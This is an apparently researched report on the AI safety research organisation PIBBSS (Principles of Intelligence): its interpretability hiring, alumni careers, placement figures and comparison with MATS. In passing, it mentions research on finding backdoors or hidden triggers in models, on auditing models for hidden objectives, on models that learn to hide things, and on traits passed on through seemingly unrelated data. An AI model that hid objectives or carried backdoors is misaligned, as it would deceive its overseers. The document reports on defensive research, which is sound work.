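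Gavin Leech's remark about the organisation's low reserves seems to date from after the large grants of 2025, because he also mentioned the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching money. If he was right, those grants had not solved the shortage. He disclosed that he was a former volunteer and was encouraging people to donate, so he had some reason to stress it. Still, his account is consistent with the grants, since an organisation can have plenty of money for next summer's fellows without having much to pay researchers over the next year.

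### The interpretability division

In March 2026 PrincInt advertised for research engineers and research scientists to join a division it called Ambitious Mech Interp. "Ambitious" interpretability aims to reverse-engineer an AI system completely, while more modest work might explain a single behaviour. The organisation formally launched the division in July as PIRAMID.

PrincInt considers complete reverse-engineering "neither necessary nor sufficient" for alignment, but still a useful target. It worries that an explanation may match a model's behaviour today without describing the mechanism that produces it. Such an explanation could fail when someone retrains the model or the model learns to hide something. PrincInt hopes that explanations based on general principles of learning will hold up better.

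Dmitry Vaintrob's team works on the theory. It looks for statistics at a level between a network's individual weights, which are too irregular to reason about one by one, and its overall score, which leaves out most of what is going on. In July the team hoped to show within a few months that one such statistic could predict and explain a change in a realistic network's abilities. Andrew Mack's team builds tools. It has given itself a year to produce methods that work on large models and plans to test them on practical problems such as finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

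Ari Brill's team makes artificial data for testing the other teams' work, using an idea from physics called percolation. Suppose someone colours squares at random on a huge grid. The first few form small, separate clusters, but once enough are coloured, one cluster stretches across the whole grid. Near the point where this changes, there are clusters of every size, and small parts of a large cluster look statistically like the whole. Brill's team uses a version with many more dimensions to generate data with a hierarchy of categories, which it thinks resembles the structure of natural data. Because the researchers built the hierarchy themselves, they can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Shai's group used sequences with known hidden states for much the same reason. Brill's team aims to publish a benchmark within a year.

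The organisation advertised two kinds of job in March. One was a remote contract to help finish papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Research engineer / scientist (contract)* gives the end date as 11 May, about seven weeks after the application deadline. The other was a full-time post for people who wanted to work there "permanently". Contractors who did very well could be considered for the full-time posts, so the contract was also a trial, much as the later affiliateships had been.

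PrincInt's advertisement *Research Scientists* offered full-time, remote posts starting in July 2026. They paid $100,000 to $250,000 a year, depending on experience and location, with four weeks of paid holiday. The organisation could sponsor visas for people in or moving to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Applicants would give a research talk and do a paid one-day trial. A senior scientist could now earn about twice as much as the best-paid affiliates, apart from exceptional cases.

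These are much closer to ordinary research jobs, but some terms were left open. Torre's *Research Scientist at PrincInt (Principles of Intelligence)*, a job-board listing, describes the post as employment, whereas the organisation itself was open to a contractor arrangement in some cases. The organisation set no end date, but it also didn't promise funding for any particular length of time. The salaries are also large for an organisation of this size. A scientist in the middle of the salary range costs $175,000 a year before overheads, nearly as much as six fellows. Even if the organisation claimed the whole matching pledge and spent it only on these salaries, the match would pay fewer than six such scientists for one year.

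PrincInt named only three members when it launched the division: Vaintrob, Mack and Brill. There are probably others, such as Jennifer Lin, who presented a method for finding learned features at the organisation's April workshop. PrincInt counts work of that kind among the output of Mack's team. It is unclear whether anyone got a job through the March or July advertisements. PrincInt said at the launch that it would be hiring, which could mean that the division was growing or that it had not yet filled the earlier posts.

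### Two years in Toronto and six weeks in London

The longest fixed term on offer was two years, for postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. Principles of Intelligence ran the posts jointly with the institute, and applications were due by 31 January 2026. The pay was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, roughly US$50,000 to $65,000. Postdocs would work on the mathematics behind interpretability, with mentors from Principles of Intelligence and two AI research institutes in Toronto. Topics included how very large networks behave on average and how to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

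Another topic was the geometry of "learning landscapes", the surfaces that describe how a network's error changes with its weights. This is close to the work of Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician and former fellow. PIBBSS reported in summer 2024, the year of his fellowship, that he hoped to supervise students and postdocs in this area. The organisation did not say whether he had a part in the new posts, but a former fellow with a university job could help create posts like these.

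For someone who wants to stay in academia, a postdoc at a well-known institute may be more useful than a better-paid job at a small charity. It also lasts two years, four times as long as an affiliate's usual first contract. But postdocs normally have to find another job when their term ends, and Principles of Intelligence did not advertise these posts as leading to permanent ones.

The residency that PIBBSS ran with Iliad was much shorter than the fellowship and was hardly a job. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields would spend six weeks working with a mentor, either in London or remotely. They would receive $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority, and could keep their academic posts. Residents would mainly produce a research proposal, and the organisers would help them seek money from other funders to carry it out. This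 might lead to a year or more of funding, though probably not from the organisers themselves.

| Post | Length | Pay | Skills sought | Known hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability contract | About seven weeks, to 11 May 2026 | Not stated | Experience in machine-learning research or engineering | None named |
| Full-time research scientist | No end date stated | $100,000–$250,000 a year | Technical PhD or equivalent, working knowledge of deep learning, Python | None named, but three existing researchers lead teams |
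| Full-time research engineer | Described as permanent | Not stated | Similar work to the interpretability contract | None named |
| Fields Institute postdoc | Two years | C$70,000–C$90,000 a year | Mathematics relevant to deep learning | None named |
| Iliad residency | Six weeks | $6,000–$15,000 in total | PhD, postdoc or equivalent in mathematics, physics or a related field | None named |

### Could a physicist or a biologist get one?

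A statistical physicist who learned some machine learning would have a good chance at the research scientist post. The organisation wanted a PhD or equivalent experience in a technical field such as mathematics, physics, neuroscience, computer science or complexity science. Applicants had to understand neural networks and be able to do scientific computing in Python. Experience of AI safety engineering was desirable, as was the ability to learn it quickly. Brill, a former astrophysicist, ended up leading this kind of work.

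The seven-week contract, by contrast, required machine-learning experience, and there would have been no time to train anyone who lacked it. Because the contract could also lead to a full-time post, it gave an advantage to applicants who were already close to the field.

It is less clear whether biologists would qualify. Biology was not among the example subjects, but the list of useful extras included coalescent processes, which a population geneticist might know about. In biology, these describe how lines of descent merge when traced back to a common ancestor. The list also included network science and theories of concepts from cognitive science. A biologist who works mainly with mathematical models could therefore make a reasonable case, particularly as the organisation did not expect anyone to know every field it listed. A biologist who had spent ten years observing ant colonies would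 find it much harder. The Fields posts and the Iliad residency suit mathematicians and theoretical physicists even more clearly.

A political theorist or evolutionary biologist can still get a funded three-month fellowship from Principles of Intelligence, but the longer research posts are nearly all for people who can contribute to one physics-based programme. This focus makes sense, because a small division gets more done if its members work on related problems, and they need to be able to check one another's mathematics. But it leaves many fellows with no obvious job to move into at the organisation, however good their summer's work.

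Physicists may also find jobs in universities. Principles of Intelligence has begun helping academics set up research groups on its agenda, and the speakers at its April workshop included physicists and computational neuroscientists from Harvard and the Hebrew University. A professor who starts such a group keeps a secure job, and the group may later hire students and postdocs. The organisation wrote in the workshop report that it hoped to announce follow-up projects within a few months, so it is too early to count these jobs.

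### Few former fellows on the staff

The organisation seems to have hired few of its staff from the fellowship. The two directors who took over in 2024 came to PIBBSS from other organisations, and Vaintrob was already an alignment researcher when it hired him. Guillaume Corlouer went from a fellowship to an affiliateship, but there is no sign that he, or any other former fellow, now has a post in the interpretability division.

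Gabriel Weil and Liokumovich stayed involved with the organisation while keeping their university posts. Weil has a seat on the board, which gives him influence but is not a research job. Liokumovich, of the University of Toronto, led a discussion at the April workshop.

Some of the other vacancies might have suited former fellows better than the physics posts did. In March 2026 Principles of Intelligence was looking for a director to run the whole fellowship, including its strategy and the selection of fellows. Earlier that year it had advertised an operations job at $80,000 to $100,000, with about 60% of the time spent planning events. A former fellow would know what the programme needed, but would have to give up most of their own research to do either job.

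## Where did fellows and affiliates go next?

PIBBSS hired few of its own fellows, so most of their later work took place elsewhere. It has named many of its alumni's employers, but has seldom said who went where and has not said how many went to each. Nearly all of the alumni whose careers are easy to follow still work on AI safety, more than half of them at universities, but these are also the people PIBBSS tends to mention.

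The table lists nine former fellows and two people who were only affiliates. The reviews of the 2023 and 2024 fellowships by Nora and Dusan and by PIBBSS list thirty fellows in total, six of whom are in the table. Many fellows from 2022 and 2025 are also missing. The missing fellows have not necessarily left the field.

| Name | Original field | Year at PIBBSS | First known role afterwards | Latest known role |
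|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Neuroscience | 2022 | AI research, probably at OpenAI | Researcher at Anthropic |
| Daniel Herrmann | Philosophy | 2022 | Unclear | Assistant professor, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
| Eleni Angelou | Philosophy | 2023 | Led a group in another fellowship, winter 2025–26 | Fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI, winter 2026 |
| Guillaume Corlouer | Unclear | 2023 | PIBBSS affiliate | Unclear |
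| Gabriel Weil | Law | 2023 | Kept his post at Touro University | Same post, plus a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI |
| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | 2024, as an affiliate | Co-founder of Simplex | Research lead at Simplex |
| Fernando Rosas | Complex systems | 2024, as an affiliate | Kept his post at Sussex | Same post, plus XOR Labs |
| Matthew Clarke | Cancer biology | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear |
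| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Mathematics | 2024 | Kept his post at Toronto | Same post |
| Agustín Martinez Suñé | Computer science | 2024 | Postdoc at Oxford | Same post |
| Joel Christoph | Economics | 2022 or 2025 | Unclear | Economist and founder of 10Billion.org |

The latest roles of Kirchner, Herrmann, Angelou, Weil, Martinez Suñé and Christoph come from the Principles of Intelligence home page as of February 2026. Kirchner was almost certainly a fellow in 2022, because he was a mentor in 2023 and is not on the lists of fellows for 2023 or 2024. Christoph is not on those lists either, which leaves two possible summers for that fellowship.

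### AI companies, universities and new organisations

Nine of the eleven have a known role in 2026. The next table counts each of them once, by main role, alongside the employers and programmes that PIBBSS has named at various times.

| Destination | Named by PIBBSS | Natural scientists | Philosophers, lawyers and economists | Mathematicians and computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |
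| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | Oxford, Harvard | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Existing safety nonprofits | Epoch, Apart, Transformative Futures Institute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New organisations | Simplex | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Further fellowships | Astra | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Return to original field, with no safety work | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean only that none of these nine people went there. For example, PIBBSS has told donors and applicants that alumni work at the UK AI Security Institute, but not who they are or how many. A list of employers can also make a few alumni look like many, because someone who works first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic adds two employers to it.

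Five of the nine are at universities. Weil, Rosas and Liokumovich kept the posts they had when they came to PIBBSS and changed what they worked on. Martinez Suñé took a new post, and Herrmann probably did too, since most of the 2022 fellows were at graduate level. For a senior academic, moving into alignment research may therefore be much less risky than it sounds, since it can mean spending a summer in London and then working on new questions at the same salary.

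Counting Clarke, four of the eleven are natural scientists. The three whose current work is known went to three different kinds of employer, but all three had worked in neuroscience, though Rosas moved between computational neuroscience and complexity science. This could easily be chance, but neuroscientists probably have less to learn than field biologists, because they already study networks whose parts mean little on their own, and many of them write code and analyse large recordings. The fellowship also recruited several biologists, such as Matthew Lutz, who studied army ants. No biologist in the table is known to have settled into a job in alignment research, though Clarke may have.

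### Jan Kirchner, from the visual cortex to Anthropic

Kirchner was a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, where he studied how the connections between neurons organise themselves as the visual cortex develops. Writing on an alignment forum as Jan, he asked which features of brains we should expect to find in other intelligent systems, much the same question as the founders of PIBBSS asked. Neurons that respond only to lines at a particular angle occur in flies, pigeons, turtles and monkeys, but they form pinwheel patterns across the cortex in only some animals. He concluded that broad principles hold across species, while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and way of life.

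Jan Kirchner went on to help write the GPT-4 technical report, according to a short Foresight Institute profile of him. He also contributed to research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a smaller model supervises a more capable one. The smaller model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Both were OpenAI projects, so he presumably worked there before he joined Anthropic. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in March 2023, about six months after the first fellowship ended, which would make this a quick change of career.

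At Anthropic he works on alignment and model safety, and has helped develop ways to audit language models for hidden objectives. Little of this work seems to depend on neuroscience. He did pass on some knowledge of his old field, though, when he mentored Nischal Mainali, the 2023 fellow who applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models.

His forum profile still describes him as a doctoral student in Frankfurt. Anyone counting alumni from such profiles would classify him as an academic neuroscientist, so even a search that covered every fellow would produce some errors.

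### Adam Shai and the founding of Simplex

Shai had spent more than a decade on the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford, before he turned to artificial networks. In 2024, while he was a PIBBSS affiliate, he founded Simplex with Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist who had recently turned down a tenure-track physics post to work on AI safety full-time.

The founders started Simplex to continue their research on belief states. That year, they set out a two-year plan in a request for donations on Manifund. They wanted to test the theory on larger networks and more realistic data, and to build benchmarks from artificial data with a known structure, so that researchers could check whether tools such as sparse autoencoders find that structure. They also planned to define abilities such as learning from examples in a prompt precisely enough to measure them.

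The organisation then consisted of only its two founders, and they said this was what limited their progress. They asked for funding to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year. PIBBSS could hardly have paid for that through the affiliateship, which funded individual researchers for an initial six months and was short of money. A scientist with a promising result and a plan of this size probably had to start an organisation or join a much larger one.

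Simplex began with a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a commitment of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which later recommended $74,000, both small sums for a research group. It had grown, or at least gained collaborators, by July 2025, when *Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) had five authors. In early August, *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) introduced Simplex as a grantee of Astera, a nonprofit that funds scientific research.

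Astera has since become an important backer of Simplex. Astera's *AI Safety* describes Simplex as its "largest effort" to make AI safer through a better scientific understanding of intelligence. On its home page, Simplex advertises for research scientists in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and for senior research scientists in the Bay Area. Shai now leads its research. He and Riechers also supervise newcomers together at MATS, where Riechers was once a scholar.

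Of the careers in the table, Shai's has had the clearest effect on other people's. A physicist or neuroscientist who wants to work on the theory of neural networks can now apply to Simplex as well as to Principles of Intelligence. Shai may also be returning indirectly to his old subject, since Simplex wants its theory to cover biological intelligence too. Astera reports that Simplex has begun to connect its findings to neuroscience.

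### Matthew Clarke and Agustín Martinez Suñé

Clarke came from cancer research and spent the summer of 2024 studying the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. In its review of that summer, PIBBSS described his "transition from biomedical research to AI safety" and said he was preparing the results for publication. PIBBSS wrote this when he had only just finished a three-month project, and neither the review nor the organisation's home page names a job he took next. He may have continued in interpretability, gone back to biology, or done some of each.

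Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist in the same cohort, has a clearer record. His project combined language models with automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. He wanted to give measurable safety guarantees for AI agents built on language models. A planner follows explicit rules, so researchers can sometimes prove things about its plans that they can't prove about a language model's suggestions.

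By the time PIBBSS wrote its review, he had an informal offer of a postdoctoral post at a leading university. The offer was evidently confirmed, since Principles of Intelligence listed him in February 2026 as a postdoctoral research associate at Oxford. He said the fellowship played "a key role" in his move into AI safety research. PIBBSS also reported that he had started setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina. It is unclear whether the programme went ahead, but if it ran for a few years, it might bring several people into the field.

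As a computer scientist, Martinez Suñé needed less retraining than most fellows, so his career is weak evidence of whether PIBBSS could move a natural scientist into a research job.

### Academics who kept their posts

Liokumovich specialises in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. He hoped his students and postdocs at Toronto would also take up singular learning theory, the subject of his fellowship. PIBBSS reported that he planned to keep collaborating with researchers in that field, and he took part in the organisation's workshop in April 2026.

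An academic like this can be worth more to the field than one extra full-time researcher. If he supervises three doctoral students on the theory, each may spend four or five years on it, and the university or a research council pays most of the cost. But he also has to teach and has other mathematical interests, and students choose their own topics. It is not yet clear how many students have followed him.

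Rosas has gone further. According to MATS's *Fernando Rosas*, he "recently shifted his research fully to AI safety". He has kept his lectureship at Sussex. He took degrees in music, mathematics and electrical engineering, and worked on communications networks before moving to complexity science and neuroscience. On his forum profile, he lists an organisation called XOR Labs before his university positions. One of his recent forum posts is about why an AI agent's best strategy can be split into beliefs about the world and a rule for acting on them, a topic close to the work on belief states that he joined as an affiliate.

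Weil still teaches law at Touro. He is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which suggests that specialists in the field take his liability proposals seriously. Herrmann, a philosopher from the first cohort, says that the people he met and the experiences he had in 2022 still influence his work, and that he now puts much of his effort into connecting academic philosophy with AI safety.

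Universities seem to suit the philosophers and lawyers particularly well. A legal scholar can publish on AI liability in an ordinary law review and get credit for it, as Weil did. A neuroscientist who starts to study language models may find that colleagues no longer regard the work as neuroscience. This may partly explain why Kirchner and Shai left academia while Weil and Herrmann stayed.

### From one fellowship to another

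Angelou was a fellow in 2023, when she tested how far prompts could steer language models. She writes in *Technical* that she had been interested in technical AI safety since 2021, first in evaluating language models and later in mechanistic interpretability. In the winter of 2025–26 she led a group on the theory of interpretability in a fellowship run by the Future Impact Group. She was due to be a winter 2026 fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

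More than two years after PIBBSS, she was still doing fellowships, although she was now leading others in one of them. This may suit a philosopher who is finishing a doctorate or wants to try several topics. It may also mean that longer-term positions are scarce for people with her interests.

Other fellows took the same route at first. When Nora and Dusan wrote up the 2023 fellowship in early 2024, fellows had already gone on to Astra (another AI safety fellowship), Apart, the Transformative Futures Institute and the PIBBSS affiliateship. If a different person made each move, then at least five of the eighteen fellows, counting Weil, had found a way to continue in the field within about six months. That is a respectable start, but some of the posts were temporary, and the review could not show where people would be two years later.

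### What the figure of 73 means

In February 2026 Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) advertised "73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities" on its home page. By the summer, in its call for applicants to the Cape Town fellowship, it wrote more loosely that "over 73 alumni" had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research.

The number is probably close to a count of everyone who took part. If the 2025 cohort had 23 fellows, 73 is the total number of fellows, which would mean every one of them was "placed". The number also barely changed between February and the summer, which is odd for a count of placements because it should rise as recent fellows find work. A count of former fellows would stay the same until another cohort finished.

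If PIBBSS also counts its affiliates, of whom there have been perhaps ten, 73 could also be about 90% of some 81 people. That would imply a 2025 cohort of about 21, which is quite plausible. An 80% success rate would require a total of about 91 people, and so a 2025 cohort of about 31. The organisation is therefore claiming that at least nine in ten alumni, and perhaps all of them, went on to a role of the kind it describes.

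Such a high rate is believable only because the categories are so broad. Most fellows since 2023 have been late doctoral students or postdocs. A fellow who spent a summer in Prague and then returned to the same laboratory to finish a thesis would count as having a role in academia. Weil, Liokumovich and Rosas would also count as placed, at universities that already employed them. "Independent research", which was not on the home page in February, is the loosest category because it requires no employer. Even with categories this broad, Shaun Raviv, the journalist in the 2024 cohort, does not clearly fit any of them.

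The figure is therefore a fair indication of the programme's size, but applicants can't use it to judge how likely they are to find a new job, whether that job would involve AI safety, or how long it would last. For that, the organisation would need to publish how many alumni work on AI safety a year or two after leaving, and how many of them already did before joining.

### How many left alignment research?

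It was normal to leave PIBBSS, and the programme was designed for fellows to do so. But when the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first cohort in 2021, it worried that fellows would leave alignment research too. PIBBSS raised the same concern in its review of the 2022 fellowship, writing that people from such different fields might have been less likely to commit to alignment for long. It had seen no sign of this by December 2022, but said it was "largely too early to tell".

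A year later Nora and Dusan were "positively surprised by the degree of lasting commitment" among the 2023 fellows, but they wrote this within months of the final symposium, too soon to know whether the commitment would last. PIBBSS was similarly hopeful after the 2024 fellowship, saying that several fellows had found ways to continue their research at universities or research organisations.

Eight of the eleven people in the table still work on AI safety in some form, and none is known to have left the field. Christoph may have, since the short description of him on the home page mentions economics and his own organisation but no current safety work. He says the fellowship sharpened his research agenda and led to publishable results. Clarke's and Corlouer's current work is unclear.

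How many fellows and affiliates now do alignment research depends a little on what counts. Kirchner, Shai, Rosas and Liokumovich clearly do it, and Martinez Suñé and Angelou probably do. Weil works on the law of AI risk, and Herrmann works on both AI safety and academic philosophy. A strict count would exclude Weil and Herrmann, but both are still interested in the problem that brought them to PIBBSS.

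These eight can't be used to estimate how many alumni stayed. Principles of Intelligence chose five of them for its home page, and PIBBSS cited the other three, Shai, Rosas and Liokumovich, as examples when asking for donations. If half of the 73 alumni had gone back to their old fields, the organisation would still have had 36 others to choose from. Six of the eight were fellows, about 8% of the 73, so the share of fellows who still work on AI safety could be anywhere from 8% to nearly all. Reports of alumni at Apart, the AI Security Institute and other safety organisations make the lowest figures very unlikely.

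Some of the seventy or so fellows have almost certainly gone back to their old work, since many had academic careers to protect and received only three months' funding. A few may also do alignment research part-time alongside an academic job, which would make it hard to count them as having stayed or left.

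## How much of this would have happened without PIBBSS?

Nobody has measured how much PIBBSS changed what its alumni went on to do. It probably made a large difference to some established academics and a smaller one to people who were already looking for a way into alignment research.

### The organisers' estimates

PIBBSS judged in its review of the first summer that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12 of the 20 fellows, mainly because many of them had known little or nothing about alignment. Some had since changed their research direction or taken new jobs, and others had begun helping to bring people into the field. Nora and Dusan thought the second summer did better at bringing in people who would not otherwise have gone into AI risk research, but they gave no number. One fellow that year named five research collaborators they would not have had without the programme.

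Fernando Rosas, the complex-systems researcher, told PIBBSS that he "had no idea of how to start" the kind of research he wanted to do, and that everything changed after the retreat in March 2024. Gavin Leech, the former admissions volunteer, wrote that when he meets impressive newcomers to AI safety, they quite often turn out to have come in through PIBBSS.

It's easy to see how a short fellowship could have this effect. For *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They gave a lot of weight to references from AI safety researchers they already trusted, and very little to ordinary academic ones, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A physicist with an excellent academic record might therefore need a few months with an alignment mentor before anyone in the field would hire them. (Some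 of the organisations also thought three months was often too short to tell who could work independently.)

Still, the organisers were judging their own programme, had no comparison group and chose which testimonials to publish. They gave the figure of 12 in a review where they also said they had applied for money to run the fellowship again.

The figure also seems to depend heavily on how little the fellows knew about alignment at the start. Most had no technical exposure to it, so PIBBSS could teach them something, but learning about a subject is a much smaller step than changing careers. Only six of the 12 had almost no contact with the idea of AI risk, so at least six had already heard of it. PIBBSS may have brought forward a move that some of them would have made anyway.

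### Three people's earlier histories

Adam Shai had probably begun interpretability research before he became a PIBBSS affiliate, judging by a grant Lightspeed recommended for it in 2023. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann used his work as an example of how PIBBSS could turn an early idea into a tested research agenda. She thought PIBBSS had most to offer to ideas still too raw for other organisations to support. But she added that Shai and his colleagues' ideas "were already relatively mature", so PIBBSS may have made more difference to other projects than to its best-known success.

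Other people also helped. PIBBSS credits its board member Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel with bringing Shai's collaborator Paul Riechers into AI safety. Riechers was also a MATS scholar, and MATS lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded, so adding up the two programmes' successes would count Simplex twice. Without PIBBSS, the belief-state research would probably have gone ahead, but with slower and perhaps weaker experiments.

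Rosas is a better example of a large effect. He had already looked into AI but found nothing that suited him. The retreat he attended was probably a five-day workshop that month on AI safety and the physics of information, which is close to his own field. Shai and Riechers might have found him eventually, because they were working on related mathematics, but there is no sign that anyone else was about to recruit him.

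The philosopher Eleni Angelou was already interested in technical AI safety two years before her fellowship. PIBBSS gave her time and support for a project but did not introduce her to the subject.

### Following the people who just missed out

PIBBSS could get a much better estimate by following the applicants it nearly accepted. In 2022, it had 20 fellows, and up to 20 other serious candidates reached an interview but did not join. PIBBSS could compare the share of each group doing alignment research two or three years later. If the shares were similar, the fellowship probably changed few careers.

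One cohort is too small for a useful comparison between fellows and near misses (applicants who were almost accepted). Suppose 12 of the 20 fellows and 8 of 20 near misses were working on alignment. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +50. With 73 alumni and as many near misses, the same difference would have an interval of about 4 to 36 points, so the effect would probably be real but could be small or large.

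The comparison is fair only if the two groups were about equally promising. Selection by application seems noisy enough that many of their members would be. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of MATS's records, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did afterwards. These figures understate how well applications predict performance, because mentors rate only admitted applicants. But they suggest that luck matters a good deal near the cut-off.

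PIBBSS also has to find most fellows a mentor, so some good candidates may miss out only because no suitable mentor is free that summer. These candidates would make an especially good comparison group. PIBBSS could go further and fill the last few places by lottery.

MATS could run this test with a single cohort. It made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

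### Comparison with MATS

In its call for autumn 2026, MATS reported that it had trained more than 500 researchers. It said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

| | PIBBSS | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni | About 73 | More than 500 |
| Selection | About 1 in 6 applicants (2022) | About 1 in 18 (summer 2026) |
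| Seniority | Mostly late PhD or postdoc (2023) | 10% had a PhD (winter 2023–24) |
| Reported outcome | 73 alumni "placed" in government, AI safety labs and universities | 80% in AI safety or security |
| Evidence on what they would have done otherwise | Organisers' estimate for 2022 | Scholars' own answers for winter 2023–24 |

The 80% figure is more informative than anything PIBBSS has published about its alumni, but it shows how many people stayed, not how many came because of the programme. In MATS's review of winter 2023–24 (MATS, 2024), 24% of scholars said that without the programme they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could give several answers. Many MATS scholars had evidently decided to work on alignment before they arrived, whereas most of the first PIBBSS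 fellows had not.

A programme can therefore keep a smaller share of its participants in AI safety and still change a larger share of their careers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 MATS scholars stay in AI safety and 50 would have worked in it anyway, while 50 of every 100 PIBBSS fellows stay and 10 would have worked in it anyway. PIBBSS would then add 40 people per hundred and MATS 30. MATS would still add far more people in total because it is about seven times as large.

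MATS has no controlled estimate of its own effect either. In *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), an analysis of a survey with 123 respondents, alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24) as benefits. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those who had done well were probably more likely to. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes including PIBBSS, also puts the share still in AI safety at about 80%, but leaves the counterfactual effect as an open question.

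Many PIBBSS fellows would probably have struggled to get into MATS if PIBBSS had not existed. In MATS's main experimental track for summer 2026, research made up half of an applicant's total score, and MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had applied for. An ecologist with full marks before this adjustment would have scored 80%, while a machine-learning researcher with the same marks would have scored 100%. This makes sense for a programme that wants people who can start experiments quickly.

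### Ryan Kidd's assessment

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, explained in 2024 why he had donated to PIBBSS. He thought MATS had the better research portfolio overall, split about evenly between basic and applied work. But AI companies and MATS already supported a lot of applied work, so he saw a strong case for an organisation that took more risks on "blue sky" research.

He expected some of this research to have a low chance of paying off. But it might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than he expects, for example because early AI systems can't be trusted to help solve it or because AI abilities jump suddenly. It could also pay off if human-level AI arrives later than he expects.

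One commenter doubted that anyone would use such research even then, because AI companies would probably carry on with easier methods that assume gradual progress and would fail if progress was fast. Kidd replied that theoretical work on agency would be most useful if AI progress stalled, or if governments halted the development of superintelligence while weaker AI systems worked on alignment. In the second case, people would need enough expertise to check what the AI systems produced. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for the research, but still hesitated to bet on it.

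Kidd's other main argument was that PIBBSS suited "Connectors", who join theory to experiment, whereas MATS mostly trains "Iterators", who develop an existing research agenda through experiments. Connectors need long training and are in weak demand, but the few who succeed can shape the whole field. He thought PIBBSS had a decent record of helping experienced academics from outside computer science, and singled out Shai, Martín Soto for his work on decision theory, and Gabriel Weil for his work on tort law.

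He had not examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, though, and urged it to publish its methods and ask for criticism. Dušan Nešić outlined the process in reply, saying that alumni, mentors and others who know PIBBSS well read the applications. He said PIBBSS relied on personal recommendations and very limited public rounds to choose affiliates. Clem Von Stengel, who ran that year's fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS was not very good at explaining its choices publicly.

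Kidd's support is some evidence in favour of PIBBSS, since he knows the field well and runs the programme that comes closest to competing with it. But he said that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative research and would rather defer to experts. He also thought his donation made little difference, given the size of the PIBBSS budget.

### Was PIBBSS becoming mainstream?

Kidd's biggest worry was the possible turn to mainstream interpretability, but PIBBSS had described its aims differently in the funding request he was responding to. It compared AI to early bridge-building, when people worked by trial and error and many bridges fell down. It wanted a science that would let engineers predict how an AI system would behave, and thought testing a system from the outside could never be enough. It expected AI companies to put plenty of effort into making current models behave well,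 but feared they would chase benchmark scores.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director, told Kidd that developing new concepts was "still the central focus of PIBBSS". Teixeira saw current AI models, like the natural systems PIBBSS had started with, as stand-ins for future AI models. He thought current models were arguably a closer match, but could still be misleading. Experiments on them were meant to improve the theories.

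Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked whether PIBBSS would admit a Darwin, a Carnot or a Shannon, none of whom seemed to depend on quick experiments with existing systems. Teixeira thought it would. He also thought that Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines, and Shannon, who founded information theory, had probably learned something from the industry of their day.

Teixeira also said that the two programmes chose people differently. The fellowship took more risks than the affiliateship and left final decisions to mentors, while the affiliateship was closer to Teixeira's own taste for quick experiments. The difference has since grown. The call for Cape Town is open to fields as varied as ecology and media studies, but the longer research posts are not open to such a wide range, so Kidd's warning now applies more to those posts than to the fellowship.

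### Do employers want Connectors now?

In 2024, AI safety organisations mostly did not prioritise Connectors. yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed people across the field and ranked the kinds of researcher that different organisations needed. Iterators came first for both safety teams at the big AI companies and small safety organisations. Connectors appeared only under independent research, where they came second.

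Teichman found that technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Kidd similarly argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that demand is starting to change as AI coding agents make engineering skill less of a barrier.

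This would be good news for a theoretical biologist who can't write much code, but it assumes that AI will take over experiments before it takes over coming up with good ideas. MATS has also not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so it is hard to know how far to trust a two-year forecast from the same kind of interviews.

The fellowships available in 2026 suggest that demand has changed less than the forecasts imply. Anthropic's four-month fellowships focus on experiments. In one project, fellows studied how a model can pass on traits, such as a fondness for owls, through data that seems unrelated to them. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* covers mostly applied subjects, including safety evaluations, robustness, misuse and the oversight of AI agents. A physicist or neuroscientist could contribute to either programme, but would probably have to leave most of their old field behind.

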